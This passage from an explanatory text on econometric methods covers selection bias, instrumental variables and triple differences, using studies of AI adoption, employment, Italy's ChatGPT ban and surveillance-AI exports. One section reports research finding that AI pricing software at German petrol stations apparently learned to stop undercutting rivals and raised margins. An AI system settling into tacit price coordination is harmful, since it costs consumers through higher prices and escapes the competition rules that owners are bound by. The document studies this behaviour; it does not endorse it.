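Both this study and Hosseini and Lichtinger's use Revelio's data to count staff, so their opposite results for junior workers probably reflect their different choices of firms and comparison groups. Identifying adopters by their advertisements for integrators selects large employers that are reorganising around AI, whereas the heavy spenders averaged 27 employees just before they adopted. Of all the adopters in the Ramp data, 34% had venture capital, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted.

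A start-up that has just raised money may subscribe to AI tools and recruit staff in the same month, which would make AI appear to create jobs. A board that approves AI and job cuts at one meeting creates the opposite bias. Suppose AI has no effect on employment, but a third of heavy spenders adopt it just after a funding round that makes them 30% larger than they would otherwise have been. The study would then estimate that AI raised employment by 10%. The later adopters used for comparison also include the kind of firm that raises money, but those firms may not have raised it yet. The measure of intensity could make the problem worse, because it divides spending after adoption by the number of staff before it, so a firm that buys licences for people it is about to hire will look like a heavy user.

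Selection can produce Hosseini and Lichtinger's result just as easily. If AI has no effect, but three in ten adopters freeze hiring for other reasons and lose 30% of their junior staff, the estimate would still show a 9% fall in junior employment.

The Ramp data show signs of such selection. In the year before adoption, the median heavy spender grew by 8.9%, while the median firm that never adopted grew by 1.6%. Even when Kharazian and colleagues compared heavy spenders with later adopters, they found significant differences in headcount in 3 of the 11 pre-adoption months they tested. They found no significant differences in those months for the lighter spenders, who showed no gain. The heavy spenders' estimated gain also rises to about 32% after eighteen months, a large effect to attribute to tools that initially cost $34 per employee a month.

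Selection also seems to explain the size of firms that adopted earlier technologies. Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Advanced Technology Adoption* that American adopters of AI, robotics, cloud computing and specialised software were already large and growing faster before these technologies became widely available. The listed firms that Rice and Guerrini studied had also been growing faster, but their employment growth slowed after adoption. Fast growth before adoption evidently does not determine the direction of the estimated change afterwards.

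Even if AI made the heavy spenders grow, total employment could fall. Suppose ten rival firms employ 100 people each. Five adopt AI, win customers from the others and grow to 105 employees each, while the other five shrink to 90. Each adopter now employs 15 more people than each non-adopter, but the industry has lost 25 jobs.

Headcount also leaves out freelancers. Stevens, in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), tracked what firms spent on online freelancers and on AI from 2021 to 2025. Firms that had relied heavily on freelancers later spent less on them and more on AI. For each dollar less they spent on freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI. A firm could do this while adding employees, and a study of its payroll would show only growth.

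Brynjolfsson and colleagues see promise in comparing adopters with non-adopters, but they cite four difficulties from Chandar and Klein Teeselink's *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026). The American studies face all four: firms choose whether to adopt AI, researchers measure adoption poorly, firms act in anticipation of AI, and one firm's adoption affects other firms.

### Danish workers and their employers

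In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Because they asked workers directly, they could count people who used chatbots without telling their employer. Over the two years after ChatGPT's launch, the earnings and hours of chatbot users changed no differently from those of non-users. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. They were also close to zero for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains.

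Users changed occupation more often. Those who moved tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to raise the average. People who take up chatbots may also be more likely to look for better jobs, so this difference may not be due to AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard also asked what each employer did about chatbots. A clerk may use ChatGPT on her own initiative, but her employer decides how many clerks to employ, and an employer that encourages chatbots is more likely to have thought about what they mean for staffing. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work where the employer did nothing to promote them, and the share was almost twice as high where employers took active steps. It reached 93% where employers encouraged use and also provided tools and training. Yet workplaces that encouraged chatbots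 showed no difference from other workplaces in employment, wage bills, hiring or departures, including among people early in their careers.

Selection could hide job losses here too, if growing workplaces were more likely to adopt chatbots. But it would have to cancel out the effects on hiring, departures and wage bills across several occupations, which seems unlikely.

Workers' use of chatbots without their employer's encouragement is a more serious limitation, because it shrinks the measured difference just as wrongly labelled non-adopters do. If 80% of workers use chatbots where the employer encourages them and 40% do elsewhere, comparing the two kinds of workplace captures only 40% of any effect that comes from workers' own use. Ruling out a gap of more than 2% between the workplaces would then rule out only effects above 5%. The comparison captures much more of the effect if AI matters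 mainly because employers reorganise work around it.

### Does the Danish result apply to American graduates?

Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard split the Danish decline by employer and found that firms adopting chatbots had not driven it. Someone with only the exposure data might have blamed AI, so the Danish result is more relevant to the American debate than an ordinary finding of no effect would be. Denmark also resembles the United States in how easily firms can hire and dismiss people and in how widely workers use generative AI.

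But the Danish records stop in December 2024. Since then, AI systems have become far more capable, and the American gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. A finding about the chatbots of 2024 is weak evidence about firms that now give whole tasks to AI agents. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a smaller step than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI, as the adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study did.

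The Danish comparison also cannot detect an effect that adopters and non-adopters share. If both hired fewer graduates because they expected AI to improve, adopters would look no different from the rest. The study therefore weakens the claim that using chatbots led firms to stop hiring young people by 2024, but it leaves open whether expecting AI to improve had that effect, or whether using AI has it now.

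### What the studies rule out together

AI had not caused a collapse in American employment by mid-2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations rose by about 4%. SIEPR calculates that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed. Exposed jobs might have grown faster without AI, so these figures do not show that it had no effect. But if AI had destroyed a large share of those jobs, something else must have created a similar number in the same occupations. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and nine in ten said that AI had not changed employment at their firms over the previous three years.

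The studies also suggest that any effect of AI on employment has not come mainly through dismissals. Departures of young workers from exposed jobs did not rise in the payroll data, junior departures fell at the adopting firms Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, and Hartley and colleagues found no significant rise in layoffs. California may be an exception, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that exposed graduates there were laid off more often. If AI has reduced young people's employment mostly by reducing hiring, the monthly counts of layoffs attributed to AI miss most of that reduction.

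The evidence on American entry-level hiring is consistent with either a substantial effect of AI or none. Payroll data show a large gap that began to open before ChatGPT, and the two studies of adopting firms conflict on whether junior employment fell or rose.

### Data that would separate planned cuts from AI's effect

None of the four main studies records what firms intended before they adopted AI, but surveys could. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 executives how they expected AI to change their workforce. On balance they expected small declines in the near term, with larger companies expecting to cut more routine clerical jobs. Yotzov and colleagues also asked about the next three years. To separate motive from effect, researchers could ask each firm how many people it expects to employ without AI, then compare that number with how many it employs two years later.

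Suppose several firms, each with 100 employees, plan to shrink to 90 for reasons unrelated to AI. Those that adopt AI end up with 86. Plans are often wrong, so AI did not necessarily cause the 4 extra job losses. If the firms that did not adopt AI end up with 88, and the adopters would have done the same without AI, then AI caused 2 of the 4.

Researchers would need payroll records that show age and occupation, linked to each firm's spending on AI and freelancers. These data are currently held separately. ADP has detailed payrolls but removes the firms' identities, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot tell which firms adopted AI. They instead grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Young workers in exposed jobs fared worst in the states with the heaviest use, but those states may differ in many other ways. Ramp has data on firms' AI spending but has to estimate their staff from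 online profiles.

The dates of hiring freezes and funding rounds would also help separate AI's effects from earlier plans. If a firm stopped hiring in March, before anyone had discussed AI, and advertised for an AI integrator in June, its loss of junior staff probably began with the freeze. A start-up that bought its first AI subscription a few months after raising money could fairly be compared with one that raised a similar amount at the same time and bought no AI. Researchers should ask firms about their plans soon, because a manager who has used AI for years may no longer be able to say how many people the firm would employ without it.

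## Using outside pushes toward adoption: instrumental variables

Researchers can sometimes estimate AI's effect without asking what firms intended, by finding an outside event that changed who adopted it. Suppose a government subsidises AI software in half of its districts, chosen by lottery. Firms in the two halves will have similar plans on average, including plans that nobody wrote down. An *instrument* is an outside influence, like this subsidy, that changes adoption and affects the outcome only through adoption.

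In the subsidised districts 35% of firms adopt AI, compared with 20% elsewhere, and average staff growth is 0.15 percentage points lower. If the subsidy matters only because it leads more firms to adopt, the extra 15% of firms account for the whole difference. Dividing by their share gives the effect on each of them, which economists call the Wald ratio:

Wald ratio = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in adoption = −0.15 ÷ 0.15 = −1.

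AI therefore reduced these firms' staff by one percent. Studies with control variables usually calculate a version of this ratio by *two-stage least squares*, which first predicts adoption from the instrument and then relates the outcome to the predicted adoption.

The ratio is correct only under four conditions. The first, *relevance*, is that the instrument changes adoption. If it barely does, the ratio's denominator is close to zero and the estimate becomes erratic. Researchers check relevance with the first-stage F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument predicts adoption. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 10 is worrying.

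*Independence* means that the instrument is unrelated to what would have happened without it. A subsidy that a government gave to its most depressed districts would violate this condition. Some experimenters offer AI to randomly chosen people because a lottery satisfies it. Some studies of protest use rain because the weather comes close to satisfying it.

*Exclusion* means that the instrument affects the outcome only through AI. Suppose every firm in a subsidised district also gets a visit from a consultant, whose advice lowers average staff growth by another 0.3 points. The ratio becomes −0.45 ÷ 0.15 = −3, three times the earlier estimate. The consultant's effect is small, but dividing by 0.15 multiplies any such error almost sevenfold.

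*Monotonicity* means the instrument pushes nobody away from AI. Suppose another 5% of firms would buy AI without a subsidy but refuse software that the government promotes, and that AI would have cut their staff by 8%. The subsidy then raises adoption by only 10 points and prevents the job cuts at these firms. The ratio is (−0.15 + 0.40) ÷ 0.10 = +2.5, a positive estimate even though AI cuts jobs at every firm that uses it.

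### Always-takers, compliers and never-takers

When all four conditions hold, the estimate describes only the firms that the instrument moved. In the example there are three kinds of firm.

| Firms | Share of all firms | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy | Effect of AI on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | Adopt | Adopt | −8% |
| Compliers | 15% | Do not adopt | Adopt | −1% |
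| Never-takers | 65% | Do not adopt | Do not adopt | Unknown |

Always-takers lose 8% of their staff to AI in both halves of the country, so their losses cancel out when we compare the halves. The compliers contribute 0.15 × −1 = −0.15, which is the whole difference. The estimate of −1 would be the same whether AI had no effect on always-takers or halved their staff.

This matters because motivated adopters are often always-takers. A firm that already wants to shrink its payroll will probably buy the software with or without a subsidy. For such a firm, AI may be a pretext for the cut, or it may make the cut feasible. The instrument removes selection bias, but it does so by leaving out these firms, whose motives caused the dispute.

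The average effect on all adopters in the subsidised districts is

(0.20 × −8 + 0.15 × −1) ÷ 0.35 = −5.

A minister deciding whether to extend the subsidy to the other districts needs the −1% effect, because the extension would change only the compliers' behaviour. A ban would affect every adopter, so a legislator considering one needs the −5% effect. In the subsidised districts, a ban would save 0.35 × 5 = 1.75% of jobs, but someone using the −1% effect would predict only 0.35%.

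Without the subsidy, always-takers are the only adopters, so a researcher can observe how their staff numbers change with AI, though never without it. The researcher can also work out how many compliers already planned to cut staff. Suppose documents from before AI show such a plan at 75% of adopters in the unsubsidised districts and at 45% of adopters in the subsidised ones. Always-takers with a plan then make up 0.20 × 0.75 = 15% of all firms, and adopters with a plan make up 0.35 × 0.45 = 15.75% of firms in the subsidised districts. Compliers with a plan are the remaining 0.75%, or one complier in twenty. The estimate of −1 would therefore mostly describe firms that had no plan to cut.

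### Algorithmic pricing at German petrol stations

The best-known study to use an instrument for AI adoption, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), is about prices rather than jobs. The researchers examined whether AI software that sets petrol prices weakens competition. The software learns from a station's past sales, its costs and its rivals' prices. Its developers report that most customers let it run without human intervention, according to a summary by two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

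German stations must report each price change to a public database within a minute, but no public record shows which stations use AI. The team therefore inferred adoption from the prices. In an earlier version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) tracked 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018, measuring how often each changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other.

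This identified 3,323 adopters, more than half of which switched in the spring or summer of 2017. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine. In December 2017, a trade magazine reported that AI pricing software had been available in Germany since the summer. The timing suggests that these stations adopted such software, but the supplier named in the magazine, a2i Systems, told the researchers it had never been active in Germany. The version accepted for publication replaced the size of price changes with two other measures, the response to oil-price shocks and the response to local weather, and classified about 20% of stations as adopters.

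Adopters were in denser areas and faced more competitors even before they adopted, so comparing them with other stations could mislead. The instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. Headquarters can offer training, technical support or money that makes adoption easier for all its stations, and it is unlikely to base a national decision on conditions at one station. When Mobil introduced electronic payment in 1997, for example, it gave owners $1,000 towards each new pump, which could cost up to $17,000. In the German data, a 10-point rise in the brand's share raised a station's probability of adopting by about 6.5 points, with an F-statistic of 35.

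The table shows the 2021 estimates for the margin, which is the price before tax minus the wholesale cost. Margins averaged about 8 cents a litre at stations that had not adopted.

| Local competition | Change in margin, cents per litre | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All adopting stations | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.2 |
| Adopter is the only station in its postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Adopter has competitors in its postcode | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
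| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

If the software only predicted demand better, it should also help a station with no competitors. Such stations showed no significant gain, but the range for them includes the +0.9 found at stations with competitors, so these two rows don't show whether better prediction explains the gain. Comparing postcodes where one of two stations adopted with those where both did gives stronger evidence, although both adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes.

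The accepted version has the same pattern but a larger average effect, with margins rising about 15%. Clark and Ershov report that margins rose by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where every station adopted, though the announcement of a later talk by Ershov (MSI, 2024) gives 30%.

### Did the stations intend to raise prices?

The instrument fails if headquarters changes its pricing policy when it introduces the software. The same problem arises when a firm's board approves AI and job cuts at one meeting, except that here the joint decision affects a whole brand. A new central pricing rule could even be mistaken for AI adoption, because many of the brand's stations would start changing their prices more often in the same month, and the estimate would then reflect the effect of the rule.

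Several findings count against this. Adoption spread gradually, and none of the five largest brands had reached 40% by the end of 2018. A brand that raised its prices across the board would also have raised them where its rival had not adopted, and the estimates show no rise there. Shell had introduced a price-matching guarantee in 2015, but leaving out Shell stations did not change the main results. The team also tried a placebo instrument, the adoption share of a different brand with a station nearby, and found no effect. This test makes a local shock less likely, but it would not detect a policy specific to one brand.

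If the software did raise margins, its users may not have planned for rivals to stop competing. Every station owner presumably wants higher margins, and one supplier, Kantify, advertised that its software could help avoid price wars, but a general wish for profit does not show such a plan. The 2021 version found that the rise took time. In two-station postcodes, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations adopted, which was not distinguishable from zero, and 3.9 cents higher after a year. When one station cut its price, the other became 18 percentage points more likely to follow within five minutes, but it became no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also almost stopped undercutting the cheaper one.

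Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival immediately matches the lower price. On that reading, the software ended price competition without an agreement between the owners. The delay fits this explanation, since pricing algorithms in simulations can take a year or more to settle on a strategy. But an owner could also have learned this by watching the rival for a year and then changed the settings, or a supplier could have designed the software to match price cuts. One supplier reported that 80–90% of owners leave the default settings alone, which makes deliberate changes by owners less likely but doesn't rule out the supplier's design.

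Prices alone cannot separate these explanations. Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities find out which software each station uses and test it in simulated markets. If two rivals share a supplier, that supplier may be coordinating their prices. If their programs are unrelated and start matching each other's price cuts only after months of simulated trading, tacit coordination can emerge without anyone designing it. The distinction matters legally because competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between rivals but not independent decisions to buy the same kind of software.

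The estimates also describe compliers, the stations that adopted because their brand made it easier. An owner who wanted to end a local price war might have bought the software without any help, and the effect at that station could be larger or smaller. An ordinary regression found almost no effect on margins. Selection bias may explain why the instrumental variable estimates differ from that result, but so may stations wrongly labelled as adopters, or a real difference in the effect between compliers and other adopters.

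### Regional industry mix and national AI growth

Where no headquarters makes the decision, researchers often use a *shift-share instrument*, which combines a region's industry mix with the national growth of AI in each industry:

predicted AI growth in a region = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × national AI growth in that industry).

Suppose AI jobs grow nationally by 2 per 100 workers in finance and not at all in farming. A region with 60% of its workers in finance and the rest in farming has predicted growth of 1.2 per 100, while one with 10% in finance has 0.2. A boom or a factory closure in one region hardly affects the national figures, so the prediction excludes most of what is specific to that region.

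*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 722 American commuting zones (local labour markets) between 2000 and 2020. It measured AI adoption by the growth of occupations that use machine-learning and data-analysis software. Employment grew less in zones with more AI. The losses were largest among low-skilled and production workers, while employment rose among the best-paid tenth.

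Exclusion fails if the industries that took up AI fastest were changing in other ways that affected jobs. A bank that hired data scientists in the 2010s may also have closed branches because customers had moved online, and towns with many bank branches would then have lost jobs even without AI. Bonfiglioli and colleagues control for robots and other information technology, but these controls help only to the extent that they capture such changes. Their data also end before ChatGPT's release.

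*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses a similar instrument for generative AI, with data from a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Twelve per cent of them used generative AI at work. Compared with non-users in similar jobs, users were 13 percentage points more likely to report that technology had removed some of their tasks and 10 points more likely to report that it had created new ones. But people whose jobs were already changing may have been quicker to try AI.

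To deal with this, Henseke grouped computer-using workers by country and broad occupation, and multiplied each occupation's AI exposure by how common AI use is in the country. The instrument predicts especially heavy use among professionals in Luxembourg, for example, where about a quarter of all workers use AI. Comparisons across occupations and countries remove anything that affects all professionals or everyone in Luxembourg. Exclusion could still fail if another change affected exposed jobs most in the countries where AI is most common, and remote work is an obvious candidate. When Henseke controlled for it, the F-statistic fell from 43.2 to 18.7, so part of the instrument's strength came from digitalisation in general.

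The instrumental-variable estimates were not statistically significant for either outcome. Using AI raised the chance of reporting new tasks by an estimated 10 points, with a range of roughly −22 to +42. This estimate equals the raw gap between users and non-users, so it is little evidence that selection produced the gap. For removed tasks, the range is about −51 to +1, which excludes the raw gap of 13 points but consists mostly of implausibly large negative effects. Henseke argues that any remaining influence of digitalisation would push the estimates up, which makes the lack of a positive effect more convincing. This is reasonable for removed tasks, but the estimate for new tasks is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

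### Neighbours, subsidies and local talent

A firm may also adopt AI because its competitors have. In *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, Wang and Wu (2025) studied about 1,800 Chinese startups from 2011 to 2020. One of their instruments was news reports of AI adoption by other companies in the same industry. An industry boom could violate independence by leading every company both to buy AI and to launch products. Exclusion fails if the competitors' AI adoption affects the startup directly, for example if they use AI to win its customers.

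Their other instrument was the number of AI policies in force in the startup's province, drawn from a collection of 3,231. Many offered subsidies or tax relief. One let firms deduct 175% of their research spending in core technologies "such as artificial intelligence". A startup could use such a tax break to develop products unrelated to AI, which would violate exclusion even if the policy's timing were random.

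Wang and Wu found that startups with more AI capability released more products. They checked their instruments by showing that the instruments predicted new products only among startups that had adopted AI. But a boom or a tax break that mainly helped ambitious startups, which also tended to adopt AI, would give the same result. The estimates with instruments were also much larger than those without, so Wang and Wu discuss only their direction. Violations of exclusion could have inflated them, as the consultant did in the subsidy example.

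The local supply of AI specialists is another possible instrument, since a firm near a large computer science department can hire them more easily. But the department's graduates may also found companies that compete with the firm, which would violate exclusion. And if specialists move to cities where firms are already growing, the instrument violates independence.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Taking AI away can reveal more about motivated adopters than subsidising it. If everyone obeys a ban, there are no always-takers. The compliers are then everyone who would otherwise be using AI, whatever their motives, and the Wald ratio is the effect on adopters.

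Italy came close to running this experiment when it banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 and allowed it again on 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the regulator gave no warning and acted to protect privacy, not because of ChatGPT's economic effects, which makes independence plausible. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italians made more use of tools for getting around the ban. The ban therefore still left some always-takers, people who used ChatGPT despite it, and they were presumably among the keenest users.

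Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. The loss of ChatGPT is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Even if everyone who lost access stopped work completely, they would have to have been producing half of all Italian output, only four months after ChatGPT's release. Some of the fall may be due to chance. Some may also reflect time spent looking for a way around the ban, which would violate exclusion.

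By contrast, *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, a study of 36,000 GitHub users, found that less experienced Italians produced more and better code in the days after the ban, while experienced programmers' output changed little except on some routine tasks. One explanation is that beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes, which they could not easily spot. Both studies measure the ban's effect on programmers in general, including those who never used ChatGPT. To estimate the effect on users, a researcher would have to divide this effect by the fall in the share of programmers using ChatGPT, counting those who evaded the ban as users.

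Bertomeu and colleagues examined the stock-market value of Italian firms in several industries during the ChatGPT ban. They concluded that the ban had reduced firms' productivity and influenced investors, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *A cautionary tale* (2023). But investors may have taken the ban as a sign that Italy would restrict other new technologies too. If so, share prices could have fallen most at firms that depend on such technologies, even if their staff had never used ChatGPT.

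Outages at AI suppliers are like very short bans, but happen more often. Exclusion fails if the same fault also disables other software that people need for work. Independence fails if outages tend to occur at the busiest times, when heavy demand overloads the servers. Workers can also put off tasks until the service returns, which makes the AI look more important than it is in daily data and less important than it is in weekly data.

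A four-week ban also cannot show much about employment. A firm that had replaced ten clerks with a chatbot would probably not rehire them for just one month, so its headcount would stay the same during the ban even if AI had caused all ten job losses.

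## Comparing AI with other products bought by the same adopters

Researchers studying governments that buy facial recognition seldom have a lottery or a sudden ban to use, but they can look at what else those governments buy. A country that imports more surveillance AI because it is rich, trades heavily with the seller or likes new technology should also import more of other advanced goods. If it doesn't, the reason it imports more surveillance AI probably has to do with surveillance.

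The figures below are invented and give the share of governments that buy each product.

| Seller and buyer | Surveillance AI | Other advanced goods |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A, repressive governments | 60% | 80% |
| Seller A, other governments | 35% | 75% |
| Seller B, repressive governments | 40% | 60% |
| Seller B, other governments | 45% | 70% |

Repressive governments are 25 points more likely than others to buy seller A's AI. They are also 5 points more likely to buy its other goods, which leaves a tilt of 20 points:

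tilt = (AI gap between repressive and other governments) − (the same gap for other goods).

Seller B's tilt is −5 − (−10) = 5 points. Subtracting it from seller A's gives a *triple difference* of 15 points.

Comparing AI with other goods removes the effect of anything that makes a country buy more of everything from a seller, such as wealth or a trade agreement. Comparing the two kinds of government removes the effect of seller A's general skill at making AI, which attracts both. Neither comparison removes the effect of a high crime rate in repressive countries, but that should lead them to buy AI from either seller, so comparing the sellers removes it. The three comparisons can't rule out causes specific to one seller's AI and one kind of buyer. For example, seller A's government might subsidise AI exports to friendly autocracies, or seller B might refuse to supply them.

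Comparing sellers can also remove too much. If repressive governments buy seller B's AI for repression too, its 5-point tilt is part of what the researcher wants to measure. In that case, seller A's full 20-point tilt is better evidence about the buyers, while the 15-point difference is better evidence about what is special to seller A.

### Triple differences that measure an effect

The same arithmetic can estimate AI's effect after a firm adopts it. Suppose adopters of call-answering software cut their call staff by 14% and their warehouse staff by 10%, while non-adopters cut theirs by 3% and 1%. Difference-in-differences gives −11 points for call staff and −9 points for warehouse staff, whose work the software cannot do. The triple difference is −11 − (−9) = −2 points.

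Olden and Møen show in *The triple difference estimator* (2022) that subtracting one biased difference-in-differences from another gives an unbiased estimate if the bias is the same in both. So −2 is the right estimate of AI's effect if the adopters' other plans would have widened the gap with non-adopters by 9 points for both kinds of staff. If those plans would have widened it more for call-centre staff, some of the −2 is not due to AI.

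*Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) shows that adjusting each difference-in-differences for control variables separately, then subtracting one from the other, can give a badly biased answer because the two estimates average over different mixes of people or firms. The paper's method averages every comparison over the group that received the treatment, here the adopters' call staff. The paper also warns against pooling all the firms that have not yet adopted into one comparison group, a common practice in ordinary difference-in-differences.

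### How researchers found 1,636 surveillance deals

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, apply this kind of comparison to international sales of facial recognition and related systems from 2008 to 2021. Their main analysis measures whether a country bought the product, not how the country used it. The estimates are therefore evidence about which countries want surveillance AI, and cannot by themselves show that it increases repression.

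No customs category covers AI, so the team started from the 1,300 references in a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Software extracted the buyer, seller and date from each source, and research assistants checked the results and confirmed 313 deals. The team then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the report, which raised the total to 1,377. Because a report about surveillance states might name an unrepresentative set of companies, the team also searched for deals by 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. This raised the total to 1,636, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215.

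For comparison, the team used United Nations trade data on 16 categories of goods associated with frontier technologies such as robotics, drones and genomics. The categories are broad and include steam turbines and radioactive materials.

The study counts a country as a mature democracy if it scores at least 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, and groups the rest as autocracies and weak democracies. This grouping is a rough stand-in for motive, since a weak democracy may want cameras to catch car thieves and a mature one may use them to monitor protesters.

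### Which governments buy from China

The average autocracy or weak democracy had 2.2 deals with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones. The average mature democracy had 1.6 and 2.4. To compare AI with other goods, Beraja and colleagues estimate, separately for each seller,

Tⱼₚ = b₀ + b₁Rⱼ + b₂Aₚ + b₃(Rⱼ × Aₚ) + controls + eⱼₚ.

Tⱼₚ is 1 if country j bought product p from the seller and 0 otherwise. Rⱼ is 1 for autocracies and weak democracies, and Aₚ is 1 for surveillance AI. The coefficient b₁ is the gap between the two groups of countries in buying other goods, and b₃ is the tilt. The estimates below control for GDP and distance, with standard errors in brackets.

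| | Chinese exports | US exports |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for other frontier goods (b₁) | −0.004 (0.003) | −0.003 (0.004) |
| Tilt for surveillance AI (b₃) | 0.222 (0.103) | −0.015 (0.077) |

China's sales of surveillance AI therefore tilt toward autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 42. The American estimate is close to zero. A regression that pools both sellers' data supports a difference between them, with a triple difference of 0.324 and a standard error of 0.103. The separate estimates could not establish this just because one is significant and the other is not. The triple difference is larger than the simple gap of 0.237 between the two estimates, probably because the controls work differently in the pooled data.

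China's foreign aid does not explain the tilt, which is still 0.218 after accounting for that aid. Another possible explanation is that American companies refused to sell, since IBM, Microsoft and Google have all restricted such exports. But the first of these restrictions, Microsoft's, dates from 2018, and American sales up to 2017 already tilted toward mature democracies by 0.230. China's tilt in those years was 0.166 (0.099). All the Chinese estimates in this check on sales up to 2017 are identical to those in a separate check that uses only Carnegie's deals, so one set may be a copying error.

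Population is harder to rule out as an explanation. Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with 167 other traits of the importing countries, one at a time. Countries with an above-median labour force had a tilt of 0.237, slightly more than autocracies and weak democracies, and those with an above-median population had a tilt of 0.215. The main regression controls for total GDP, and when two countries have the same GDP, the one with the lower income per person has more people. Autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer, so some of their tilt toward Chinese cameras may come from having large populations to police and crowded roads to manage. The lack of a similar tilt toward American systems counts against this explanation, unless poorer countries choose Chinese systems because they are cheaper. The researchers cannot compare prices, because they know the contract value of only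 about 5% of deals and don't know how much equipment each deal covered.

### Announced deals and customs records

A further problem is that the AI data come mostly from announcements, while the data on other goods come from customs records, which include a shipment of turbines whether or not the seller wants publicity. An American company might keep quiet about selling cameras to a dictator, which would make American sales look less tilted toward dictatorships than they are.

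Beraja and colleagues answer that companies do announce such sales, citing an American company's press release about a deal with Kuwait. Their comparison of China with the rest of the world also changes little when they leave out American exports. The 0.222 figure uses only Chinese exports, so unannounced American sales cannot affect it. It would overstate China's tilt toward autocracies, though, if Chinese companies advertise their sales to friendly autocracies but avoid drawing attention to sales in democracies, where they may be controversial.

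The two sources also use different units, since one counts deals and the other records the value of shipments. The main analysis avoids this problem by measuring only whether any trade took place, but that makes the other goods a weak test. The tiny standard error on their gap implies that almost every country bought almost every category from China, so sales could differ little between regime types. A second version uses the amount of trade, which can vary much more. By this measure, Chinese sales of other goods are only 0.03 standard deviations higher to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, and the additional gap for surveillance AI is 0.81 (0.34). The small gap for other goods is therefore not just a result of the yes-or-no measure.

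### Purchases in years of unrest

A country's political system changes slowly, so it does little to explain why a government bought cameras in one year rather than another. Beraja and colleagues therefore used a database of events drawn from news reports to measure unrest in each country and year. Their regression includes a term for each country and one for each year.

An autocracy or weak democracy was 7.3 percentage points more likely (standard error 4.1) to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year when its unrest was one standard deviation higher. Controlling for each country's trend, total trade and GDP raises the estimate to 9.7 points (standard error 4.8), which is just statistically significant. Purchases were no higher two years before the unrest, so governments do not seem to have stocked up long in advance.

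In mature democracies, the estimate is −5.5 points (4.9). The gap of 12.8 points between the two kinds of country is about twice its standard error. A burst of press attention could lead researchers to find both more unrest and more deals, but it should do so in democracies too, so the gap is evidence against that explanation.

The comparisons with other products and sellers are weaker than the paper suggests. For China's other frontier goods, the estimated relationship between unrest and imports is 2.3 points, with a standard error of 6.1. The paper reports this as no relationship, but the range of about −10 to +14 includes the 7.3 estimated for AI. The estimate for American surveillance AI is positive, and too imprecise to rule out a response as strong as the one for Chinese AI.

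Arms are a different kind of comparison, because a government that wants to suppress protest has an obvious use for them. Autocracies and weak democracies also imported more Chinese arms in years of unrest, while Chinese investment in their infrastructure and construction did not change. If a government buys arms and cameras in the same crisis, it is probably trying to strengthen its control, not just receiving more attention from China. But the arms then confound any estimate of the cameras' effect.

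### Imports of AI and the decline of elections

Beraja and colleagues also examined an index of 27 facts about each country's elections, such as whether the government harassed the opposition. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw their elections deteriorate more between 2005–2007 and 2018–2020. Each additional standard deviation of imports went with a fall of 0.56 in the index (0.21). At least two explanations fit:

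- effect of AI: surveillance AI → worse elections
- wider effort to consolidate power: surveillance AI ← drive for control → worse elections

In the first case, police use the cameras to identify opposition organisers, so the opposition can no longer campaign. In the second, a government alarmed by protests buys cameras and arms and manipulates the next election, which it would have done even without the cameras. The paper favours the second reading, suggesting that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control".

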